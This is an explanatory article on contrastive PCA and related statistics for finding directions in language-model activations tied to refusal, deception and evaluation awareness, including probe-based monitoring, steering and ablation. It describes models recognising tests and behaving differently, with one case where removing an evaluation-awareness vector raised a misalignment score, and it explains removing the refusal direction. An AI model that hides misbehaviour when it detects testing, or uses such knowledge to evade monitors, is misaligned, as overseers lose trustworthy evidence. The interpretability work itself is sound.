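# Contrastive dimensionality reduction for finding safety-relevant directions in language-model activations

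## What does it mean to find a direction in a model's activations?

Contrastive dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods for comparing two datasets. Dimensionality reduction replaces measurements that have thousands of coordinates with a few numbers that keep most of their structure. The contrastive versions keep the structure that is stronger in a target dataset than in a background dataset. Researchers developed them largely for genomics and neuroscience, where the effect of a disease or a stimulus is often small compared with variation common to all samples, such as variation from ancestry or laboratory batch. The best-known version, contrastive PCA, subtracts a multiple of the background's variation from the target's.

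Language models produce similar data. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and AI safety researchers search those numbers for signs that the model will refuse a request, is deceiving its user or has recognised that it is being tested. The researchers usually use simpler tools than contrastive methods, which only a few of them have tried for this, mostly in 2026.

### Activations and the residual stream

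A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

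vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt yields 1,600 activations.

Most studies keep only the activations at the prompt's last token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. But these activations can miss a signal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition in six open-weight models. In one of them, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token signal was clear in the earliest layers and close to chance after that, while averaging over all tokens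 revealed a signal in the middle layers. A direction is therefore specific to a layer and reading position, and a researcher who fails to find one may only have looked in the wrong place.

A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations. To project an activation a onto v, we multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add the products, which gives a single number, vᵀa. The claim that a behaviour corresponds to a direction means that this number is high when the behaviour occurs and low when it does not, across prompts that otherwise have little in common. A stronger claim is that later layers use this number, so changing it would change the behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn against inferring the second claim from the first, because classifiers applied to activations detect correlations, which need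 not be causes.

### Variance, covariance and PCA

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first rises with the length of the prompt, and the second is 1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it will answer. Four prompts give the activations (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The model refuses the first two prompts, one long and one short, and answers the last two, also one long and one short.

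The mean is the average of each coordinate, here (0, 0). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean, which is 100 for length and 1 for refusal. The covariance matrix C has these variances on its diagonal. Its other entries are covariances, each the average product of two coordinates' deviations from their means. A covariance is positive when the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Here the covariances are zero because the model refuses long prompts as often as short ones. When plotted, the four points are the corners of a rectangle ten times as wide as it is high.

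The variance of the projections onto a direction v is vᵀCv. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the v that maximizes this variance, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, which the matrix stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. In the example, the first component is length, with 100/101 or about 99% of the variance, and the second is refusal, with about 1%. PCA uses no labels, so nothing in the calculation identifies refusal as the direction of interest.

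Real prompts obey the same arithmetic. If half of them trigger a behaviour and half do not, then

C = W + ¼ddᵀ

where W is the average covariance within the two halves and d is the vector from one half's mean to the other's. The behaviour as such enters through the second term. Topic, length and format vary inside both halves and so add to W, and in a mixed collection of prompts they will usually dominate it. The first component lines up with d only when the gap between the halves is large compared with the spread inside them. That can happen if one half asks about weapons and the other about recipes, but then the halves differ in topic as well.

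Measurements on language models fit this argument but cover only parts of it. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, applied PCA to last-token activations and found in a case study that the top component mainly captured the format of the response, not its content. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into local regions instead of running one PCA over all of them. Some of these regions correspond to topics, such as superheroes, catheters and needles, or American cities. These examples show that topic can organise activations, but not how often it does. Differences in length often come from the choice of datasets. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that before any correction, benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters,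 compared with 113 for users' opening messages to a chatbot.

Researchers who have labels usually use a difference of means or a linear probe instead of PCA. The difference of means is the average activation under one condition minus the average under another. In the four-prompt example it is (0, 2), which lies entirely along the refusal coordinate. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard version as a logistic regression on one layer. The probe's weights also define a direction, the one along which the classifier best separates the two labels.

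### Refusal, deception and evaluation awareness

Refusal is the easiest of the three behaviours to observe and label because it appears in the model's output. For example, a user asks for instructions for building a bomb, and the model replies that it cannot help.

A model deceives only if what it asserts differs from what it represents as true. MASK, an honesty benchmark, consists of prompts that press a model to contradict its beliefs. In a scenario of this type, a model might state in a neutral conversation that a drug failed its trial, but tell a customer that the drug succeeded when instructed to act as the manufacturer's spokesman. A model that had the fact wrong from the start could produce the same sentence without deceiving anyone. Researchers therefore cannot label a statement as deceptive from its text alone and have to establish separately what the model believes.

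Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and possibly to change its behaviour accordingly. It is more an internal state than a behaviour, and it may leave no trace in the text. Heidari and Memarian's team gave their six models prompts from MASK and had another model grade the responses for explicit signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero. Following an earlier study, the team uses pairs of prompts that share a task but differ in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

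### Detection, steering and ablation

The simplest use of a direction is detection. Each new activation is projected onto the direction, and an alarm is raised if the result crosses a threshold. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the threshold. Heidari and colleagues built their direction as a difference of means over 16 prompt pairs, then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the test with ten different samples. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. That is well short of what an alarm would need, and picking the best of dozens of layers inflates the result. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction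 ranked negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. Researchers measure its effect by comparing the behaviour rate, which is the share of responses that show the behaviour, with and without steering. Sometimes they compare an average grade instead. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8% in one case. If the vector represents evaluation awareness, the original score understated the model's misalignment because the model recognised the test. Effects vary considerably between models. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, steering towards "evaluation" raised the average grade for voiced awareness, on a scale from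 0 to 3, by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths, so researchers also need to check the general quality of the text when they measure a behaviour rate.

Ablation removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

new activation = a − (vᵀa)v

Researchers often remove the component at every layer and token position so that later layers cannot add it back. If the model depends on the direction, the behaviour should weaken. For refusal, the score is the change in the refusal rate. If a model declines 95 of 100 harmful requests before ablation and 10 afterwards, the rate has dropped by 85 percentage points. Counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a quick way to measure the refusal rate, but a response can omit the apology and still contain nothing harmful, so careful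 studies also grade the content.

A direction can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. In the same six models, the projection barely predicted which individual responses would voice awareness of a test. Its rank correlation with voiced awareness stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four models the peak correlation was lower than that of random directions. Steering along the direction nevertheless made models voice awareness more often. A direction's AUROC is therefore no evidence that steering with it will work, or vice versa.

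### Why researchers want such directions now

Until recently, developers could learn much of what they needed from a model's outputs and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work with nearer-term benefits because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports, based on its own pre-release testing, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

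Companies already use activations for monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal system, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigating agent. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described misuse monitors that start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Running probes first makes sense because a projection takes a few thousand multiplications, while running a second model takes billions.

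Translating activations into text is an alternative to finding directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not stated. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey reports that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

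### What else the direction may encode

A direction that separates two sets of prompts may encode any difference between them. In the four-prompt example, suppose the researcher had collected only the long prompt that the model refuses, (10, 1), and the short one that it answers, (−10, −1). The difference of means would be (20, 2), which points almost entirely along the length axis. This direction separates the two prompts perfectly, but it would put the short prompt that the model refuses on the same side as the one it answers.

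Devbunova found the same fault in real activations. Studies of evaluation awareness commonly train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the two sets matched for length, then had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled 98.8% of the standard benchmark questions and 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but none of the evaluation prompts written as conversation. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to detect layout.

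Training a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, MuTual, and the new probe was trained on some of them. It labelled all the others as evaluation, but a probe that had learned to recognise MuTual would do the same.

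## How does contrastive PCA separate target variation from background variation?

Devbunova could correct the first probe only after suspecting that it had learned layout. Contrastive PCA requires a background dataset that contains nuisance variation, such as layout, but not the variation of interest, so the researcher does not have to name the nuisance variation in advance.

Abid, Zhang and colleagues described the method in a 2017 preprint, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*. They published it in 2018, with more comparisons, as *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*.

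### The calculation

The target X and the background Y must have the same coordinates, but they can differ in size, and their samples need not come in pairs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each dataset's own mean from its samples.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices, C_X and C_Y.
3. Choose a contrast parameter α of zero or more and form the matrix C_X − αC_Y.
4. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually the top two, and project the target onto them.

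The top eigenvector is the unit vector v that maximizes

vᵀC_Xv − α vᵀC_Yv

which is the target's variance along v minus α times the background's variance along v. For a given α, this takes about as long as ordinary PCA.

Step 1 centres each dataset separately, which removes the difference between the target and background means. The method is designed to find structure within the target data, not to distinguish target samples from background samples.

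Suppose half the target prompts trigger a behaviour. The target covariance is then C_X = W + ¼ddᵀ, where W is the covariance from nuisance variation and d is the difference between the two halves' mean activations. If no background prompt triggers the behaviour and the nuisance variation is the same, the background covariance is C_Y = W. With α = 1, C_X − αC_Y = ¼ddᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along d. This recovers the direction without labels showing which target prompts trigger the behaviour. In practice, the nuisance variation never matches exactly between the two datasets, and both covariance matrices are estimates, so the choice of α matters.

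### What α controls

At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target. As α grows, the leading directions move towards the background's null space, the directions along which the background does not vary. For very large α, the method amounts to projecting the target onto that null space and running PCA there.

An example with three axes shows the effect of intermediate values of α. The axes are uncorrelated in both datasets, so they are the eigenvectors at every α and only their order changes. Each axis's score is its target variance minus α times its background variance.

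| Axis | Target variance | Background variance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 2 | Score at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | −8 | −35 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Contrastive PCA ranks the first axis highest for α below 0.75, the second between 0.75 and 3.33, and the third above 3.33. The first axis has the most target variance, but its background variance is nearly as large. The second has the largest excess of target variance over background variance, 3 units. The third has an excess of only 0.9, but its target variance is ten times its background variance.

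Abid and colleagues proved that varying α from zero to infinity finds exactly those directions for which no other direction has both higher target variance and lower background variance. All three axes meet this condition. The theorem therefore rules out directions that are worse on both measures, but it provides no basis for preferring one value of α to another.

Abid and colleagues' software narrows the choice of α automatically. It tries 40 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000, and computes the top components for each. It then compares every pair of subspaces by multiplying the cosines of the angles between them. The product is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if one contains a direction perpendicular to every direction in the other. A clustering algorithm groups similar subspaces, and the user sees one plot from the middle of each group. Abid and colleagues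 used three groups in their experiments.

The candidate subspaces depend on how many components we request. If we request one in the three-axis example, contrastive PCA selects the first axis for 9 of the 40 values of α, the second for 6 and the third for 25. The software would return one plot for each axis, and the user would have to decide which one matters. If we request two components, there are only two candidates, the first and second axes for α below about 1.01 and the second and third axes above it. The user also chooses the range of α to search. Abid and colleagues extended it to 1,000,000 for one dataset of body-sensor readings.

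### Digits over grass and mouse proteins

In the standard demonstration, Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass to make 5,000 target images of 784 pixels each. The background was 5,000 other photographs of grass with no digits. Ordinary PCA on the target mixed the zeros with the ones, and its first component gave most weight to pixels near the edge of the image, which show mostly grass. Contrastive PCA with α = 2 produced two clusters, one for each digit. Its first component had positive weights where the ones are drawn and negative weights where the zeros are.

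Photographs of the sky gave similar results to photographs of grass, so a background can work if its pixels vary together in roughly the same way as the nuisance variation in the target. But this is an easy test, because the researchers built the target by adding a signal to a known nuisance. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated it with six contrastive methods in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, and all six separated the digits reasonably well. The test therefore shows that background subtraction can work, but it can't be used to choose the best method.

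The second demonstration uses real measurements of 77 proteins in mice. The target had 270 samples from mice that had received electric shocks in a learning experiment. Some of these mice had a form of Down syndrome. The background had 135 samples from mice with neither the shocks nor the syndrome. Abid and colleagues withheld the diagnoses from the method and used them only to judge the result. PCA showed no clear groups, while contrastive PCA showed one group of mice without Down syndrome and another made up mostly of mice with it. Eight other dimensionality reduction methods separated the mice less well.

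How the data separate depends on α. In *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019), the two groups start to separate at α = 1.7, and at α = 36.7 the Down syndrome group splits in two. That split could reflect a real subtype or result from the large α, and a researcher can't tell which from the plot alone. Contrastive PCA provides no p-values, and it returns a leading direction even when the two datasets have the same structure. Abid and colleagues checked that the original grouping was not a coincidence by shuffling the diagnoses among the points, which spread the diagnoses across both clusters, but this check is possible only when the diagnoses are known.

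Hawke and colleagues describe a test that needs no such labels. It measures the angles between the main directions of variation in the target and background datasets, then repeatedly draws new backgrounds from the pooled data to estimate how large those angles would be if the target had no structure of its own. A significant result indicates that the target does have such structure, but not that any particular component captures it.

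### Why the best α is often above 1

If the target is the background plus an independent signal, subtracting the background covariance once should leave the signal's covariance, so α = 1 should be best. *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) noted that larger values of α often work better in practice and that no theory explained why.

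de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, offer an explanation based on sampling error. The error in an estimated variance grows with the variance itself. In the three-axis example, the first axis has a true excess of 1 and the second an excess of 3. But the first excess is the difference between two large numbers, 10 and 9, each of which is uncertain. With 100 normally distributed samples per dataset, the first axis would appear to have the larger excess about one time in six. Raising α above 1 penalizes the high-variance axes, where these errors are largest.

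One simulation used data with 100 dimensions, ordered from highest to lowest variance. Dimensions 71 and 72 had twice as much variance in dataset A as in dataset B, and dimensions 81 and 82 had twice as much in B. With 100,000 samples, plain subtraction found all four. With 1,000 samples it failed, because sampling errors in the high-variance dimensions were larger than the true differences. Setting α = 2 recovered dimensions 71 and 72, but other values gave wrong answers that looked equally plausible. In a second simulation, α = 2.6 worked but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

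Contrastive PCA can produce clear clusters that don't reflect variation specific to the target. In one experiment with photographs, the target dataset contained happy and angry faces, and the background dataset contained neutral faces of the same people. The automatic procedure gave two candidate values of α, 0.2 and 1.7. At 1.7, the first component separated happy faces from angry ones. At 0.2, the faces formed cleaner clusters, but the clusters reflected skin colour, which varies equally in both datasets. A researcher without labels might well have chosen 0.2 because its clusters were cleaner.

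### Generalized contrastive PCA

To remove α, de Oliveira and colleagues divide the difference in variance by the total. Generalized contrastive PCA finds the direction v that maximizes

vᵀ(C_X − C_Y)v / vᵀ(C_X + C_Y)v

The score is 1 if only the target varies along v, 0 if both datasets vary equally, and −1 if only the background varies. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of each score but leaves the directions unchanged, so the method also works for comparing two datasets when neither is just a background.

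The calculation first rescales the space so that the combined variance is equal in every direction. It then finds the eigenvectors of the rescaled difference and converts them back to the original coordinates. The components are orthogonal in the rescaled space but generally not in the original one. The accompanying software includes slower versions that make them orthogonal in the original space.

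In the three-axis example, the scores are 1/19 ≈ 0.05 for the first axis, 3/5 = 0.60 for the second and 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 for the third. Generalized contrastive PCA therefore picks the third, whereas contrastive PCA with α = 1 picks the second. Both choices are valid. Removing α changes the criterion from absolute to relative excess variance, and the data cannot determine which criterion the researcher should use. If the behaviour of interest lies along the second axis, the parameter-free method ranks it below the third, where the absolute excess is much smaller. The generalized contrastive PCA paper acknowledges that α could be useful when the researcher already knows whether the pattern lies in high-variance or low-variance dimensions.

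A variant that divides by the background variance alone separated happy from angry faces in the photographs without a parameter to tune. In recordings from rat hippocampus, the symmetric version revealed replay of earlier activity, while contrastive PCA revealed it when computing two components but not 48.

### Low-variance axes in small samples

Dividing by variance causes problems for axes with very little variance. An axis with a target variance of 0.001 and a background variance of 0.0001 has the same score as the third axis, 0.82, although it may carry nothing but noise. When there are fewer samples than coordinates, some axes always have no variance in either dataset, and scoring them would require division by zero.

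De Oliveira and colleagues handle the second problem by running PCA on the two datasets stacked together. They discard the components whose variance is numerically zero, solve the problem in the remaining space and convert the answer back to the original coordinates. This prevents the division by zero, but it removes only directions with no variance in either dataset, so a direction that varies in the target but not in the background stays in.

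The difference matters for language models because their activations can have more dimensions than there are prompts. With 500 target prompts, 500 background prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, as in Llama-3.1-8B, each centred dataset spans at most 499 dimensions, and the two together span at most 998. That combined space typically contains 499 independent directions along which the background sample does not vary. Each gets a perfect score of 1, even if both sets of prompts came from the same source. The method cannot rank these directions, and their scores reflect the shortage of samples rather than anything about the model.

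Contrastive PCA has a milder form of the same weakness. Abid and colleagues found it in a nonlinear version of their method, which first expands the data into many correlated features. The background then had a large null space, where the method applies no penalty, so subtracting the background had little effect. They also showed that the error in the leading direction shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the size of the smaller dataset. The mouse data had 77 coordinates and 135 background samples. Matching that ratio with 4,096 coordinates would take about 7,200 prompts in each dataset. This estimate is rough because the formula omits constants that depend on the data, but it is far more than the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used to compute their difference of means.

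### The plain variance ratio

A simpler score is the target variance divided by the background variance:

r = vᵀC_Xv / vᵀC_Yv

In the three-axis example, r is 1.11, 4 and 10, so the third axis again ranks first. Dividing the top and bottom of the generalized contrastive PCA score by the background variance gives (r − 1)/(r + 1), which rises with r. The two scores therefore have the same leading directions as long as the background has some variance in every direction.

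The ratio is much older than contrastive PCA. Maximizing it is a generalized eigenvalue problem, C_Xv = rC_Yv. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) pointed out in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* that standard numerical software already solves such problems. De Oliveira and Sjulson accepted the equivalence in *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"* (2025). *DPCA* (2017) had already proposed a method of this family, on the grounds that a brute-force search for α is impractical for large datasets.

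The two groups still disagree about whether the method is supervised. Woller and colleagues think it is, because the researcher sorts the samples into two datasets. De Oliveira and Sjulson reply that a supervised method learns to reproduce its labels, whereas theirs uses them only to set up the comparison. In practice, the researcher must know which dataset each prompt belongs to, but not which target prompts show the behaviour.

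Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, argue that the real objective is the ratio of target variance to background variance, and that contrastive PCA only approximates it. They derive the contrastive PCA formula by using a linear approximation to the division by background variance and assuming that the target variance changes little near the best direction. The derivation relates the two objectives, but it doesn't show that a researcher interested in the absolute excess of target variance over background variance should use the ratio.

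Their practical points are stronger. On 10,000 samples with 1,000 features, contrastive PCA took almost two minutes, while the ratio method took a few seconds. The original contrastive PCA software also uses ordinary PCA to reduce any dataset with more than 1,000 features to 1,000 before the comparison. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, this step would discard the directions with the lowest target variance, which might contain a faint signal.

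Studies disagree on whether the ratio is more accurate than contrastive PCA. Carilli and colleagues report that the ratio separated mice with and without Down syndrome better than contrastive PCA did. Tu, Foss and Zhao (2021), in *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset*, found that the ratio beat PCA but not contrastive PCA on the same collection of mouse data. Both studies used the same objective, so the disagreement must come from which samples they used or how they prepared them.

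Scaling the data before contrastive PCA can change the result a great deal. Carilli and colleagues scaled every protein to a variance of 1 in the target and, separately, in the background, so only differences in how proteins vary together could affect their result. The same scaling would set all six variances in the three-axis example to 1 and erase every difference between the datasets.

### An online version, and the return of a parameter

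The ratio breaks down if the background has a direction of zero variance. Carilli and colleagues suggest adding a small number μ to every diagonal entry of C_Y, which gives each direction some background variance. Golkar and colleagues instead blend the background covariance with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They maximize

vᵀC_Xv / vᵀ[(1 − β)I + βC_Y]v

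where β runs from 0 to 1. At β = 0 this is ordinary PCA, and at β = 1 it is the plain ratio. Apart from an overall factor, the blend is the same as adding μ = (1 − β)/β, so the two remedies find the same directions.

Both corrections add a parameter that must be chosen, so the ratio is no longer parameter-free when samples are scarce enough to need correction. In the three-axis example, the first axis ranks highest for β below 0.19, the second between 0.19 and 0.83, and the third above 0.83. Varying α produced the same sequence.

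The blended version seems easier to tune. Golkar and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data, digits overlaid on natural images, and the mouse proteins. They counted a setting as good if a linear classifier could separate the known groups with more than 90% accuracy after projection. The range of good settings was wider for β than for α.

Golkar and colleagues mainly wanted an online algorithm, which processes one sample at a time and never stores the whole dataset. Target samples move the estimated directions towards high target variance, and background samples move them away from high background variance. On the mouse data, the estimate converged to the result of the full calculation. The algorithm could help with activations, which take up a lot of storage when recorded for millions of tokens, but Golkar and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

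### Unique component analysis

Unique component analysis, developed by Tu and colleagues, also subtracts background covariance but computes the penalty α from the data. It scales every feature in both datasets to a variance of 1, then finds the direction with the most target variance among those whose background variance is at most 1. This limit is the variance that uncorrelated noise would have in every direction after scaling. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the maximum target variance increases as the limit is raised. The method uses this multiplier as α, and the components are again the top eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y.

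In the three-axis example without scaling, the cap excludes the first axis, whose background variance is 9. Unique component analysis then picks the second axis because it has more target variance than the third. Any α between 0.75 and 3.33 also picks the second axis. Unique component analysis can therefore pick a different axis from the ratio, even though neither has a parameter to tune. The result also depends on the cap of 1, which has a natural meaning only after scaling.

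On the original mouse comparison, the method separated the groups about as well as contrastive PCA. Its main advantage is that it accepts several backgrounds, each with its own cap and penalty. Pooling them into one dataset is simpler but can hide nuisance variation. Suppose the cap is 1, and a direction has a variance of 3 in one background and 0.5 in each of five others. If the six backgrounds are equally large and have the same mean, the pooled variance is 0.92, so the direction is allowed. Separate caps would exclude it because its variance in the first background is above 1.

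Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a harder mouse problem, in which the target mice entered a new environment before they received a shock. Normal mice learn to associate the environment with the shock, but mice with Down syndrome do not. The backgrounds were three groups of mice with Down syndrome. No single background separated the normal target mice from those with the syndrome well, and pooling all three was only slightly better than using some of them alone. Giving each background its own penalty separated the target mice most clearly.

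The difference between pooled and separate backgrounds was larger for photographs of actors showing seven emotions. The researchers tried to isolate fear, using the other six emotions as backgrounds. The emotions remained mixed together with a pooled background, but with separate backgrounds the frightened faces were well separated from the happy and disgusted ones. The researchers judged both results from plots and knew the labels, so the comparison does not show how often separate backgrounds would help a researcher without labels.

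## How do difference of means, probes and contrastive PCA differ on the same data?

Language-model researchers often create labels themselves, for example by collecting one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers. They can then use the difference of means or a trained probe instead of contrastive PCA.

### The formulas

Call activations with the behaviour positive and those without it negative. The difference of means is

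δ = mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations

The difference of means, δ, is the vector written as d in the earlier covariance formulas. It depends only on the class means, so it would not change if both classes became ten times as spread out around those means.

Fisher's linear discriminant also takes the spread into account. Its direction is

w = W⁻¹δ

where W is the average covariance within the two classes. Many papers write it as Σ⁻¹δ. Among all directions, this one has the largest squared gap between the projected means relative to the variance within the classes. Multiplying by W⁻¹ shrinks the parts of δ that lie along high-variance directions, where a gap of a given size separates the classes less well.

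A logistic-regression probe has weights w and an offset b that minimize

average of log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀa + b))) + γ‖w‖²

over the labelled activations a, where y is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term grows when an activation falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second keeps the weights small. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, a probe without the penalty (γ = 0) approaches the discriminant's direction as the data grow. With classes of equal size and a very large γ, its direction approaches δ instead.

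PCA on paired differences needs matched pairs, such as the same request with and without a harmful detail. It computes the activation difference dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for each pair, averages the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ and takes the leading eigenvector.

Contrastive PCA compares only spread, so whether it can find δ depends on which prompts go into which dataset.

### A two-axis example

Let the first axis be topic and the second behaviour. In both classes, the variance is 25 along topic and 1 along behaviour, and the two are uncorrelated, so W = diag(25, 1). The means differ by δ = (2, 3), so the positive prompts differ from the negative ones in behaviour but also lean towards certain topics.

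The table gives each method's direction, its cosine with the behaviour axis (1 for a perfect match, 0 for perpendicular), and the AUROC of a detector that projects activations onto that direction, assuming normal distributions. A slash separates the rows of a matrix.

| Method | Vector or matrix | Direction | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 3) | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
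| Fisher's discriminant | (2/25, 3/1) | (0.03, 1.00) | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| PCA on the pooled data | [26, 1.5 / 1.5, 3.25] | (1.00, 0.07) | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Contrastive PCA, positive against negative, α = 1 | [0, 0 / 0, 0] | none | none | none |
| Contrastive PCA, mixture against negative, α = 0.9 | [3.5, 1.5 / 1.5, 2.35] | (0.82, 0.57) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| The same, α = 1 | [1, 1.5 / 1.5, 2.25] | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
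| The same, α = 1.1 | [−1.5, 1.5 / 1.5, 2.15] | (0.34, 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| The same, α = 2 | [−24, 1.5 / 1.5, 1.25] | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The difference of means gives the topic gap of 2 almost as much weight as the behaviour gap of 3. But prompts within a class typically differ by much more than 2 in topic, so the topic gap is a poor guide to a prompt's class. The discriminant divides the topic gap by 25, which nearly removes it. PCA on the pooled data finds the topic axis because it has the most variance.

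Contrastive PCA finds no direction at α = 1 when the positive class is the target and the negative class is the background. Centring each class removes δ, and the two covariance matrices cancel. Other values of α leave (1 − α)W, whose leading direction is topic for α below 1 and behaviour for α above 1. The behaviour axis leads for α above 1 only because it has the least variance, so contrastive PCA would pick the same axis if the two classes had identical means.

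*Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* avoids this problem by using the whole dataset as the target and the data outside the class of interest as the background. The target is then a mixture of both classes, as in the earlier derivation, which assumed matching nuisance variation. Without that assumption, the matrix for equally large classes and α = 1 is

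½(C₊ − C₋) + ¼δδᵀ

where C₊ and C₋ are the covariances of the positive and negative classes. In the example the first term is zero, so contrastive PCA returns δ exactly. If the positive prompts covered a wider range of topics, with a topic variance of 35 instead of 25, the first term would add 5 to the topic entry. The cosine with the behaviour axis would fall from 0.83 to 0.33, while the difference of means would stay where it was. The choice of background therefore matters even when the labels are correct.

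### Why a larger α resembles the discriminant

When the two covariances are equal and α is above 1, the eigenvector equation for the mixture can be rearranged to give

v ∝ (W + kI)⁻¹δ, with k = λ/(α − 1)

where λ is the leading eigenvalue. This is Fisher's discriminant with the same number k added to every variance. At α = 1.1, k is about 27, which largely evens out the variances of 25 and 1. At α = 2, k is about 1.3, so the topic gap counts for much less. At α = 3.29, k reaches zero and contrastive PCA returns the discriminant itself. Beyond that point, the direction moves towards whichever axis has the least variance. Here that is behaviour, but in real activations it could be almost anything.

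Even with unlimited data, a larger α can remove a nuisance component from the difference of means, so values of α above 1 can work better for reasons besides sampling error.

The plain variance ratio gives the discriminant without any tuning. For the mixture and the negative class, the ratio is

1 + ¼(vᵀδ)² / vᵀWv

The direction that maximizes this also maximizes Fisher's criterion. Generalized contrastive PCA has the same leading direction, so it also returns Fisher's discriminant. Both methods are useful because they need no labels within the target, but they have no advantage over the discriminant when labels are complete and covariances are equal.

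### PCA on paired differences

Let μ be the average of the paired differences, which equals δ. The matrix used by PCA on paired differences is their second moment:

average of dᵢdᵢᵀ = cov(d) + μμᵀ

The first term describes how the differences vary from pair to pair, and the second contains the average shift. If the average shift is large compared with the variation, the leading eigenvector is close to δ.

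In the two-axis example, suppose the researcher pairs positive and negative prompts at random. Then cov(d) is diag(50, 2) and the second moment is [54, 6 / 6, 11]. The leading direction lies mostly along the topic axis, and its cosine with the behaviour axis is 0.14. Careful matching might reduce the topic variance of the differences from 50 to 1. The second moment would then be [5, 6 / 6, 11] and the cosine would be 0.85, close to the 0.83 of the difference of means. Matching reduces the variation in topic differences between pairs, but it leaves the constant topic gap of 2 in both estimates.

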